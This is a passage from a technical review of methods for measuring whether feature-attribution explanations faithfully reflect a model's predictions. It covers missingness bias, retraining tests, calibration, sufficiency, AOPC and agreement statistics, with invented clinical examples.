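$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Bigr)$$

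𝒟 stands for complete inputs and 𝒟′ for inputs in which each unit has the same chance of being hidden. Class(f(x)) is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, so its averages over 𝒟 and 𝒟′ are the shares of inputs that the model puts in each class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the shares are equal. If a model classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90 per cent of the reduced ones, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37.

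The measure only compares totals, so it can miss large changes. If the predictions for half the scans changed from "tumour" to "healthy" and the rest changed the opposite way, the bias would be zero even though every prediction was different.

The measure can also be positive when nothing is wrong. On complete records, the invented model calls the 10 per cent of patients with low blood pressure high-risk. With everything hidden, it calls everyone low-risk, which is reasonable when nothing is known. The measure is still ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Part of any measured bias may therefore be a reasonable result of having less evidence.

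### Retraining on reduced inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test that computes attribution scores for every training and test input and replaces the highest-scoring share of each input with a constant. It then trains a new model on the modified training set and measures its accuracy on the modified test set. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. Because the new model is trained on modified inputs, the modified test inputs resemble its training data.

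The procedure requires many training runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five times for each method at each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) covers eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. It reports results only for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, because that many runs were not feasible on the much larger ImageNet.

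For an audit, the more serious problem is that the retrained model isn't the model in use. Suppose the hospital's model used A and C but ignored the note B. Deleting A would lower its probability from 0.90 to 0.40. A model retrained without A would learn to use B and stay about as accurate, so under ROAR A would appear to matter little. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant variable is removed.

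Retraining can also reward a selection that encodes the answer, a form of label leakage. For example, a method might keep only the lactate when the prediction is high-risk and only the blood pressure when it is low-risk. A model trained on these records could ignore the values and predict the class from which column is filled. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives this as a reason to avoid retraining on the explanations under test.

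Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ROAR score can improve while the explanation becomes less informative. In their example, each input has two features, both coin flips, and the label equals the first. The attribution map marks whichever feature the model treats as important. Removing the marked feature destroys the information about the label only if it is the first feature. Replacing every map with a fixed one that always marks the first feature gives the best possible score, because removal then always destroys that information, even though the fixed map contains no information about the model.

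The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several attribution methods, though blurring can't add information about the model. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling, which spreads each high score over its neighbours, improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later variant of the test, the counts were 78 and 76.

Blurring seems to help because it makes the test remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. On bird photographs, a model retrained with a random half of the pixels removed was 71 per cent accurate, but accuracy was 28 per cent when the removed half was a single random rectangle. Neither selection used the original model.

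### One evaluation model trained on random masks

A cheaper approach trains one evaluation model on randomly masked inputs and uses it to score every explanation method. Random masks give the model no chance to learn a code that links the pattern of gaps to the label. Jethani and colleagues choose the evaluation model's weights θ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\mathrm{surr}}(y\mid m(x,s);\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

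F(y | x) is the true distribution of the label y given the complete input, s is a random subset of units, and m(x, s) is the input with every unit outside s masked. When the loss is at its minimum, the evaluation model returns F(y | x_s), the probability of each label given only the units in s.

If the invented model's probabilities match the actual death rates, this evaluation model would return 0.70 for C alone, as in the last row of the table above. That is the patient's correct risk given only a high lactate, but the installed software would still output 0.40. Hase and colleagues object more generally that a separate evaluation model may not reflect the model that makes the decisions.

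*F-Fidelity* also uses one model for all methods, a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on random masks, but it avoids extreme inputs. Fine-tuning hides up to a share β of the units. In the test, Zheng and colleagues hide a random sample of the units on the list, or of those outside it, and never more than the same share β of the whole input. With M units and s of them on the list, the share they hide outside the list is

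$$\alpha^-=\min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta M}{M-s}\right)$$

where α⁻ with the subscript "orig" is the share that the tester asked for. For a list of five hours out of 24 and β = 0.25, the test hides at most six of the other 19 hours.

*F-Fidelity* checked its method by degrading working explainers with increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking was known in advance. The method recovered that ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. The cap is a limitation for short lists, because the test can measure whether hiding six other hours matters, but not whether the five listed hours reproduce the prediction on their own.

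### Preparing the deployed model

Developers who control training can avoid a stand-in by training the deployed model on inputs with missing evidence. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. They also compared five absence operators. Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of operator.

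*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to RoBERTa, a language model whose original training included a mask symbol, and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. This training lets a tester examine the same model that makes the decisions, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model and isn't allowed to change it.

Missingness bias also depends on the model's architecture. Jain and colleagues found much less of it in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, than in a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. Dropping the hidden patches instead of blacking them out reduced the bias further. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, has built-in support for missing data, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature increased the bias on two of their three tabular datasets.

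### Calibrating the original model's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores z that the model produces for a reduced input and computes

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

It fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected scores predict the class that the model chose for the complete input. A model with ten classes needs only 110 fitted numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimization finds the best solution in seconds. The recommended practice is to fit a separate correction for each level of removal, because the bias depends strongly on how much is missing.

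They tested this on eight medical datasets: brain scans, chest X-rays, tissue slides, two sets of exam questions and three sets of tabular records. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost. The tests removed up to 15 of every 16 image patches and up to nine tenths of the words or table columns, so they cover the heavy removal needed when an explanation may show only a few pieces of evidence. They replaced image patches with black patches, words with a nonsense word, and table values with column averages.

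Fine-tuning the models on reduced inputs, the main alternative to MCal, left a missingness bias of 0.0007 on brain scans, between 0.02 and 0.03 on the other two image datasets, and about 0.006 on the tabular ones. On the exam questions it left 0.15 and 0.17. MCal often left less bias than fine-tuning, without changing the underlying model. Much of its advantage may come from using a separate correction for each level, since a single correction for all levels usually did worse than fine-tuning. In longer runs on the tabular data, fine-tuning sometimes left less bias than MCal.

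On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also scored better on sufficiency. Sufficiency measures how far the outputs for reduced inputs are from the full-input prediction, and the fitting reduces that distance, so some of the gain is automatic.

If a yes-or-no model produces one log-odds score, the correction at a given k can only stretch and shift that score. Unless it reverses the scale, it can't change which of two equally long lists gives the higher probability, but it can move a list's probability across the decision threshold. Adding 1 to the log-odds in the invented model would raise A alone from 0.70 to 0.86 and C alone from 0.40 to 0.64. C would appear sufficient for a high-risk decision that the installed software would not make. An auditor who uses calibration should also report the uncorrected result.

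### Deletion and masking compared

Delaunay measured the effect of the absence operator on a language-model classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. The 100 inputs were synthetic triage notes and pairs of sentences for which the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. Each score below is the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over five list lengths (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words). The test either removes the listed words or keeps only those words.

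| Test | Deletion | Mask symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's top words removed | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Sentence pairs, random words removed | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, only KernelSHAP's top words kept | 0.260 | 0.383 |
| Triage notes, only KernelSHAP's top words kept | −0.065 | 0.019 |

Delaunay attributes the differences to the mask symbol, which is absent from the original training data of models of this type. The row for random words is the best evidence for this, because random words are mostly unimportant, yet replacing them with mask symbols lowered the probability by 0.10 more than deleting them did. As a result, KernelSHAP's lead over random selection shrank from 0.46 to 0.29.

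In the last row, the negative number means that the model gave the predicted class a higher probability from the top words alone than from the whole note. This effect disappeared when mask symbols filled the gaps. The operator can also determine which of two closely matched methods scores higher. On the same triage question, removing LIME's top words lowered the probability slightly more than removing KernelSHAP's under deletion (0.464 against 0.453), but slightly less under masking (0.406 against 0.426).

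Changing the absence operator shifted the attribution methods' results by up to 0.12, much more than switching from whole words to word fragments did. These results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence for a general rule, but an auditor with time for only one extra check would probably learn more from trying a second operator than from trying smaller units.

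## Measures of fidelity and decision agreement

Once a tester has decided how to remove evidence, the model gives three probabilities for each record: p for the full input, p(S) for the short list S alone, and p(∖S) for everything except the list. Most fidelity measures can be computed from these probabilities with simple arithmetic.

### Keeping the list and removing it

Decision agreement is the share of records on which the short list and the full input lead to the same decision:

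$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[d(p_i(S))=d(p_i)\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of records and d(p) is the decision at probability p. The bracket counts as 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they don't. Fidelity error is the mean absolute difference between the two probabilities:

$$\text{fidelity error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|p_i-p_i(S)\bigr|$$

An audit needs to measure both fidelity and decision agreement. A fall in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the decision with an error of only 0.04, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it unchanged with an error of 0.40. The decision is certain to stay the same only when the error is smaller than the distance between the full-input probability and the threshold. In their abstract, Nnamdi and colleagues claim higher decision agreement than other methods, but their results tables give fidelity errors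 and no agreement figures. Their average error of 0.040 at k = 5 is small, but the number of changed decisions depends on how many patients are close to the threshold.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and co-authors published in 2020 for explanations of text classifiers. Both use s, the model's probability for the class it predicted on the full input. s is p if that class is high-risk and 1 − p if it is low-risk.

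$$\text{sufficiency}=s-s(S),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s-s(\setminus S)$$

Lower is better for sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness. Sufficiency can be negative, as it was on Delaunay's triage notes, so rises and falls in the probability can cancel out when averaged. If half the lists lower the probability by 0.20 and the other half raise it by 0.20, average sufficiency is zero but the fidelity error is 0.20. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) counts every such rise as zero. This prevents the cancellation but also hides lists that raise the probability.

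For the invented patient, whose full-input probability is 0.90, the results are:

| k | List | Probability from the list | Decision | Fidelity error | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.40 | changes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | A, or B | 0.70 | kept | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.70 | kept | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A and C, or B and C | 0.90 | kept | 0 | 0.20 |

Sufficiency equals the fidelity error in every row, because no list raises the probability above 0.90. The two tests conflict at k = 1 as well as at k = 2. At k = 1, C scores best on comprehensiveness, although it is the only single unit that produces the wrong decision.

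In hospital data too, choosing lists by comprehensiveness alone would have favored those that reproduce the model less well. Nnamdi and colleagues choose lists with a search that rewards candidates for matching the full-input probability. Without that reward, the fidelity error at k = 5 rose from 0.040 to 0.080, while comprehensiveness improved from 0.111 to 0.137. The gain in comprehensiveness is modest relative to the variation across five training runs, but a related experiment had a similar result. When the search matched log-odds instead of probabilities, the error rose from 0.030 to 0.054 and comprehensiveness rose from 0.097 to 0.131.

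Papers use "sufficiency" for different quantities, so their published figures are hard to compare. A score of 0.2 is good in some papers and poor in others. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a list scores 1 if it keeps the decision and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is decision agreement. Carton and colleagues subtract the loss from 1, so higher scores are better. Nnamdi and colleagues use the word to mean accuracy against the true outcomes.

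### Curves over all budgets

LIME, SHAP and saliency rank every unit, so a tester can also test the whole ranking. A deletion curve shows the probability as the tester removes units one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and shows the probability as the tester restores the units in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve. A small deletion area means the probability fell early, and a large insertion area means it rose early.

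The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) expresses the deletion test as an average loss. In the version used by Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, it is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_j\})\bigr]$$

where M is the number of units and r₁ is the highest-ranked. Edin and colleagues call this comprehensiveness. If the removals start from the lowest-ranked unit instead, they call the result sufficiency, and lower is better.

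The invented model treats A and B alike, so only three rankings are distinct. The areas below are calculated by joining the points of each curve with straight lines and setting the total width to 1.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Deletion area | Insertion curve | Insertion area | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.617 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.400 |
| A, C, B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.717 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.717 | 0.300 |
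| C, A, B | 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.617 | 0.367 |

The ranking A, C, B scores best under insertion and worst under deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, which hides this disagreement between the two tests. The combined score puts A, B, C first with 0.033, ahead of A, C, B with 0. At k = 2, however, the winning ranking displays A and B, which reproduce the probability less well than A and C.

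The same work also reports the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest set of units whose removal changes the predicted class. For the invented patient this set is A and B together, since removing any single unit or any other pair does not bring the probability below 0.5. Of the measures here, it comes closest to answering the nurse's question about what she would have to delete to clear the alarm.

### Testing the scores themselves

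When an explanation shows numbers beside the units, the numbers need a test of their own. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and co-authors, checks whether the scores predict the effect of changing the input. If the tester removes a random set of units D, and φᵢ is the score of unit i, it is

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i-\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus D)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

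The result depends heavily on how the tester draws D. If the tester removes one unit at a time from the invented record, the saliency scores predict every loss exactly, so their infidelity is zero, while the Shapley values score 0.042. If the tester removes two units at a time, the Shapley values still score 0.042, but saliency scores 0.083 because it predicts no loss when the tester removes A and B together. The ranking of the two methods reverses, so readers can't interpret an infidelity ranking unless the paper also reports the distribution of removals.

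For LIME, testers often report the local fit of the surrogate, the simple model g that LIME fits to the real one. The common measure is a weighted R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

The weights π are those LIME used in fitting, and f̄ is the weighted average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), a LIME surrogate explained only 21.7 per cent of the variance in a neural network's class probabilities. The paper contrasts this with the high fidelity of its own method, but it measured that method's fidelity as the share of sampled points on which its surrogate and the network gave the same class.

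A surrogate's fit to a model's outputs can differ from its agreement with the model's decisions. At q = 0.5, LIME's surrogate for the invented model misses all eight outputs by exactly 0.125, for an R² of 0.73. It still gives the right decision for seven of the eight subsets (87.5 per cent). Its one wrong decision is on the subset containing only C, where it predicts 0.525 instead of 0.40.

Other papers report a loss instead of a fit. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines "fidelity" as the average loss between the surrogate's predictions and the model's, so lower fidelity is better, which the paper calls somewhat paradoxical. Both forms measure how well g imitates the model, without testing the short list itself.

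### Two measures that use the true outcomes

Papers on short explanations often report fidelity error alongside AUROC and expected calibration error, which both compare predicted probabilities with patients' outcomes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into B bins of similar probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who died:

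$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, ȳ_b the share who died and p̄_b the average predicted probability.

Neither AUROC nor ECE uses the full-input prediction. If showing only the short lists halved every patient's predicted probability, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient at 0.90 would drop to 0.45 and lose the high-risk label. Or suppose that 11.5 per cent of patients die, as in the main dataset of Nnamdi and colleagues, and every patient's prediction from the short lists is 0.115. The ECE would be zero, but almost none of these predictions would match the full-input predictions.

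Their results contain a conflict of this kind. At k = 10, SHAP's lists had a lower fidelity error than the lists from their own search (0.024 against 0.035) but a higher ECE (0.299 against 0.283). They interpret SHAP's higher ECE as weaker alignment with the model's calibration, but that doesn't follow, because their full model is itself poorly calibrated. In a separate analysis, the full model had an ECE of 0.259 and five-unit lists had 0.254. Lists that copied the model perfectly would also have had 0.259, so the five-unit lists' lower ECE means slightly better agreement with the outcomes, and an auditor can't count it as fidelity.

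AUROC remains useful for measuring how much predictive information is lost. Nnamdi and colleagues report 0.806 for the full model and 0.800 for five units, so very little was lost. But the reader of an individual explanation wants to know whether the list gives that patient's result, which AUROC does not measure.

### High agreement from uninformative lists

Decision agreement can be misleadingly high when one decision is much more common than the other. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 patients as low risk and the other 10 as high risk. An explanation method then selects lists of evidence so uninformative that the model, given only those lists, classifies every patient as low risk. Agreement is 90 per cent, even though the classification changes for all 10 high-risk patients.

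Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given the shares of "high" and "low" in each set of decisions. In this case p_e is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. Another method might keep 85 of the 90 low-risk decisions and 5 of the 10 high-risk ones. Agreement is again 90 per cent, but kappa is 0.44.

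*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports an example from a related problem, in which two automatic judges labelled whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. The judges agreed on 82.3 per cent of cases of one type, with a kappa of 0.35. They agreed less often on another type (80.8 per cent), but kappa was higher (0.42).

Kappa becomes erratic when one decision is very rare. If the model flags one patient in 100 and the lists flag a different one, agreement is 98 per cent and kappa is about −0.01. *Exposía* (2026), which studies the grading of academic writing, describes the same failure in a related statistic. A separate agreement figure for each decision is easier to interpret. For the lists that always yield "low risk", agreement is 100 per cent on the low-risk decisions and zero on the high-risk ones.

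Sufficiency is open to the same trap. Carton and colleagues tested a classifier that looks for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Given an empty text, the classifier predicted "no attack", so an empty list counted as perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment. They correct for this by dividing by the loss that an empty list would cause:

$$\text{normalized sufficiency}=1-\frac{s-s(S)}{s-s(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{normalized comprehensiveness}=\frac{s-s(\setminus S)}{s-s(\varnothing)}$$

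For the invented patient, the empty record lowers the probability by 0.70, so A alone has a normalized sufficiency of 0.71 and C alone has 0.29. On the Wikipedia comments, lists for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty ones after the correction. On a fact-checking dataset, the correction removed a gap in comprehensiveness between "supports" and "refutes", which suggests that the gap came from the model's default answer. The correction fails when emptying the input does not lower the probability. For a patient whose record holds only C, the invented model gives "low risk" a probability of 0.60, but it gives 0.80 for an empty record, so there is no loss to divide by.

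Comparing an explanation with random lists of the same length detects much of this without special formulas. In the invented model, a random single unit keeps the decision two times in three, with an average fidelity error of 0.30. Every possible pair keeps the decision, so 100 per cent agreement at k = 2 does not show that a method chooses well. SHAP's two highest-ranked units, A and B, reproduce the probability with an error of 0.20, which is worse than the average of 0.067 for a random pair.

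In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans and compared them with removing image patches in random order. When they blacked out the patches, random order gave a deletion area of 0.355, and six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead switched off the model's attention to the patches, random order scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336. Without the random baseline, the best scores under the two approaches, 0.346 and 0.336, would look similarly good. They also calculated results for each diagnosis before averaging, so that common diagnoses didn't dominate the average.

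A report on decision agreement should therefore give the agreement for each decision separately at each k, beside the agreement for random lists. It should also report groups of patients separately where the data allow. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps in explanation fidelity between subgroups, on datasets with quite different shares of positive cases.

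### Why an average over budgets can mislead

DeYoung and co-authors also average sufficiency and comprehensiveness over the five list lengths that Delaunay later used, from 1 to 50 per cent of the words. For a 200-word text, the lists contain 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. If readers see five words, at most one of the five results comes from a list they could have received.

Longer inputs make the problem worse. Edin and colleagues suspect that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals change nothing and dilute the average. Adding 17 irrelevant units to the invented record reproduces the effect. A ranking that starts with C, A, B has a fidelity error of 0.50 at k = 1 and zero at every larger budget. One that starts with A, B, C has an error of 0.20 at k = 1 and k = 2, and zero afterwards. Averaged over all 20 budgets, the errors are 0.025 and 0.020, which look almost the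 same even though only one of the rankings leads to the right decision at k = 1.

Some researchers score the early part of the curve. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops after the first 20 per cent of the input and includes a random order for comparison. Poolpol and colleagues report both the whole curve and its first 30 per cent. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 on the full deletion curve, where lower is better, but Gradient Attention Rollout led on the early part, with 0.110 against 0.117. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the order really changed.

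Even an early cut-off may be too coarse for a list of five. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) notes that removing few features per step requires many runs of the model, while removing many makes the curve hard to read. With steps of 5 per cent and 200 image patches, the first step already removes ten patches. Fidelity at the displayed k therefore has to be tested directly.

### Why AOPC scores of different models aren't comparable

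When explanations of two different models get different AOPC scores, the higher score does not necessarily mean more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each add up four weighted inputs and return 1.0 when all four are present. One weights the inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Because the models are linear, the weights are the correct attribution scores. These correct explanations get an AOPC of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second model relies mostly on a single input.

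Interactions between inputs also limit the score. If either of two inputs is enough to produce part of the output, removing just one has little effect. In an example model with two such pairs, no ranking can score above 0.60. In a second model, where both inputs of each pair are necessary, no ranking can score below 0.65, so its worst possible explanation scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first model.

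The proposed correction places each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach on the same input and model:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The limits for the invented patient are 0.30 and 0.40. The ranking C, A, B has an AOPC of 0.367, which becomes 0.67 after normalization.

The exact procedure tries every ranking, so it is practical only for very short inputs. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds rankings one unit at a time and keeps only the best few partial rankings at each step. They run it once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest, doubling the number of rankings they keep until both scores stop changing. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, but one set of news articles required 1,000. Keeping five for a hundred-word text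 takes on the order of 50,000 model runs instead of 100, which took about a minute for BERT, a fairly small language model, on one graphics processor.

Edin and colleagues applied this to twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. For short restaurant and business reviews, the highest achievable AOPC was about 0.3 on one model and 0.8 on another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the maximum on the first but quite poor on the second. Normalization often changed which model looked more faithful. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 between the original and normalized rankings of models. For rankings of attribution methods on a single model, it was never below 0.81, so comparisons within one model are much safer. They found eleven studies that had compared unnormalized scores across models, including the one by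 Hase and colleagues.

Even after normalization, the best attribution method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another for longer reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates the methods' assumptions, but they haven't tested this.

Fidelity measures for short lists probably need similar caution. On five of six datasets, Carton and colleagues found that human-annotated evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest. The annotations were the same, so the difference came from the models. An auditor could report the best and worst lists of k items beside the displayed one. With 24 hourly windows and k = 5, testing every list takes 42,504 runs per patient, though a search would need fewer.

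### A proof that the measures can reverse each other

Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can reverse each other's rankings, using one model, one input and three sets of attribution scores. The input has four units, and the model gives the predicted class a probability of 1.0 when all are present. Removing units 1, 2, 3 and 4 individually lowers that probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. The proof also uses the probabilities when only two units are kept, which are 0.05 for units 1 and 2, 0.35 for 2 and 3, 0.30 for 3 and 4, and 0.25 for 1 and 4.

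The tester computes infidelity by removing one unit at a time, and applies the other two measures to the top two units.

| Scores for units 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

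Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of removing each unit on its own, but keeping only its top two units preserves almost none of the probability. Any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders, so no measure can replace another.

The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur. All three lists reproduce the decision poorly, since even the best keeps a probability of only 0.35. However, the reversals don't come from evidence against the prediction, because adding a unit never lowers the model's output in this example.

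To locate the source of such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues split each measure into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester runs. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a favourable response from the model. The aggregation combines the assessments into one score. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including these:

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
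|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the list alone | little of the probability lost | none needed |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the list | much of the probability lost | none needed |
| AOPC | the input without the top 1, 2, 3 and more units | much of the probability lost | mean |
| Insertion area | the top 1, 2, 3 and more units alone | high probability | mean |
| Infidelity | the input after random changes | predicted and actual change match | mean |
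| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random sets of one size | predicted and actual change, as a pair | correlation |

AOPC and comprehensiveness use the same assessment and differ only in what they compare. Decision agreement and fidelity error aren't among the eight, but they fit the scheme. Both make the same comparison as sufficiency, but decision agreement assesses it by whether the decisions match, and fidelity error by the size of the gap.

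Small changes to one component of a fidelity measure can drastically change the result. Faithfulness correlation measures whether removing units with a larger total score leads to a larger loss of probability. For the Shapley values of the invented patient, the correlation is −1 when the tester removes one unit at a time and +1 when the tester removes two. Extreme values are common with only three comparisons, but the scores and the model are the same in both cases.

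### Faulty instruments or different questions

Disagreement on this scale could mean that the measures are bad. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and co-authors which concluded that some fidelity measures aren't reliable enough for real use. *AttributionLab* (2023) provides more direct evidence by testing measures on neural networks whose correct attributions are known by design. When the test replaced pixels with values the networks hadn't encountered in training, rankings from removal-based measures matched the known answer substantially less well. This measurement fault is one of the removal artefacts described earlier. Comparing models by raw AOPC is also a mistake, which normalization largely corrects.

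Sampling error cannot explain the four-unit proof, because its calculations are exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims, and that a reader might interpret a bare list as any one of them. They apply this to US credit notices, where the law and the purpose of the notice narrow the choice of claim.

However, Shanklin and colleagues' argument against the "faulty instrument" view is a little too quick. They argue that because their framework reproduces each measure exactly, the measures must differ in what they define, not in how well they estimate it. But any formula perfectly measures whatever it computes. AOPC may measure the average over all budgets exactly and still be a poor guide to a list of five. They themselves leave open whether some choices, such as the replacement for removed features, belong to the claim or to the measurement.

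In practice, an auditor can often tell the two apart. If a ranking of methods changes when the tester deletes evidence instead of replacing it with mask symbols, or repeats the test with a differently seeded copy of the model, the measurement may be unreliable. If sufficiency and comprehensiveness still disagree after those checks, as they do for A and C against A and B, both are probably correct, and their average would measure neither property. Decision agreement and fidelity error, at the k that readers see, directly test whether a short list reproduces the model's decision and its probability. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the list, and should be reported separately.

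## Choosing which units to show

An auditor can use decision agreement and fidelity error to test an existing list of units, or to choose the list by searching for the k units that best reproduce the prediction.

### Why the top scores can make a poor list

Taking the k highest-scoring units works well if each unit adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which other units are present. Redundant units don't meet this condition, so for the invented patient, ranking by Shapley value selects A and B, while a search over all pairs selects A and C.

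Ranking also fails when units matter only in combination. A second invented model shows this with three other units:

- D, a prescription for digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear
- E, a blood test showing kidney failure
- F, an age over 80

The probability starts at 0.10. It rises by 0.50 if D and E are both present, and by 0.30 if F is present. The threshold is again 0.5.

| Units present | Probability | Decision |
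|---|---|---|
| D, or E | 0.10 | low risk |
| F | 0.40 | low risk |
| D and F, or E and F | 0.40 | low risk |
| D and E | 0.60 | high risk |
| D, E and F | 0.90 | high risk |

The Shapley values are 0.30 for F and 0.25 each for D and E. At k = 2, ranking by these values therefore selects F and either D or E, which gives 0.40 and the wrong decision. Showing D and E together would have kept the decision.

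A better scoring method can't fix this at every budget. The best single unit is F and the best pair is D and E, but any ranking that puts F first also has F in its top two, so it can't select D and E as the pair.

Nnamdi and colleagues give a clinical example of such a combination, in which a radiology report of fluid in the lungs changes the meaning of a drop in oxygen. Their model can't represent this interaction because it has separate networks for the hourly measurements and the reports, and adds their log-odds. A report therefore can't change an oxygen value's effect on the combined log-odds. Interactions can still occur among the hours, which one network processes in sequence, and among the report chunks, which the other network averages.

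### Greedy, exhaustive and beam search

Greedy addition starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever unit brings the output closest to the full-input prediction. Choosing five of 24 hours this way takes 110 model runs (24 + 23 + 22 + 21 + 20). It avoids redundant units, because once A is on the list, B adds nothing and C adds 0.20. But it misses D and E, because it picks F first and then neither D nor E helps on its own.

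Greedy removal starts from the full record and repeatedly drops the unit whose removal matters least. It takes 285 runs to get from 24 hours to five. At k = 2 it finds the best pair in both invented models. At k = 1 it fails on the second model because it has already dropped F and must keep D or E, either of which gives only 0.10.

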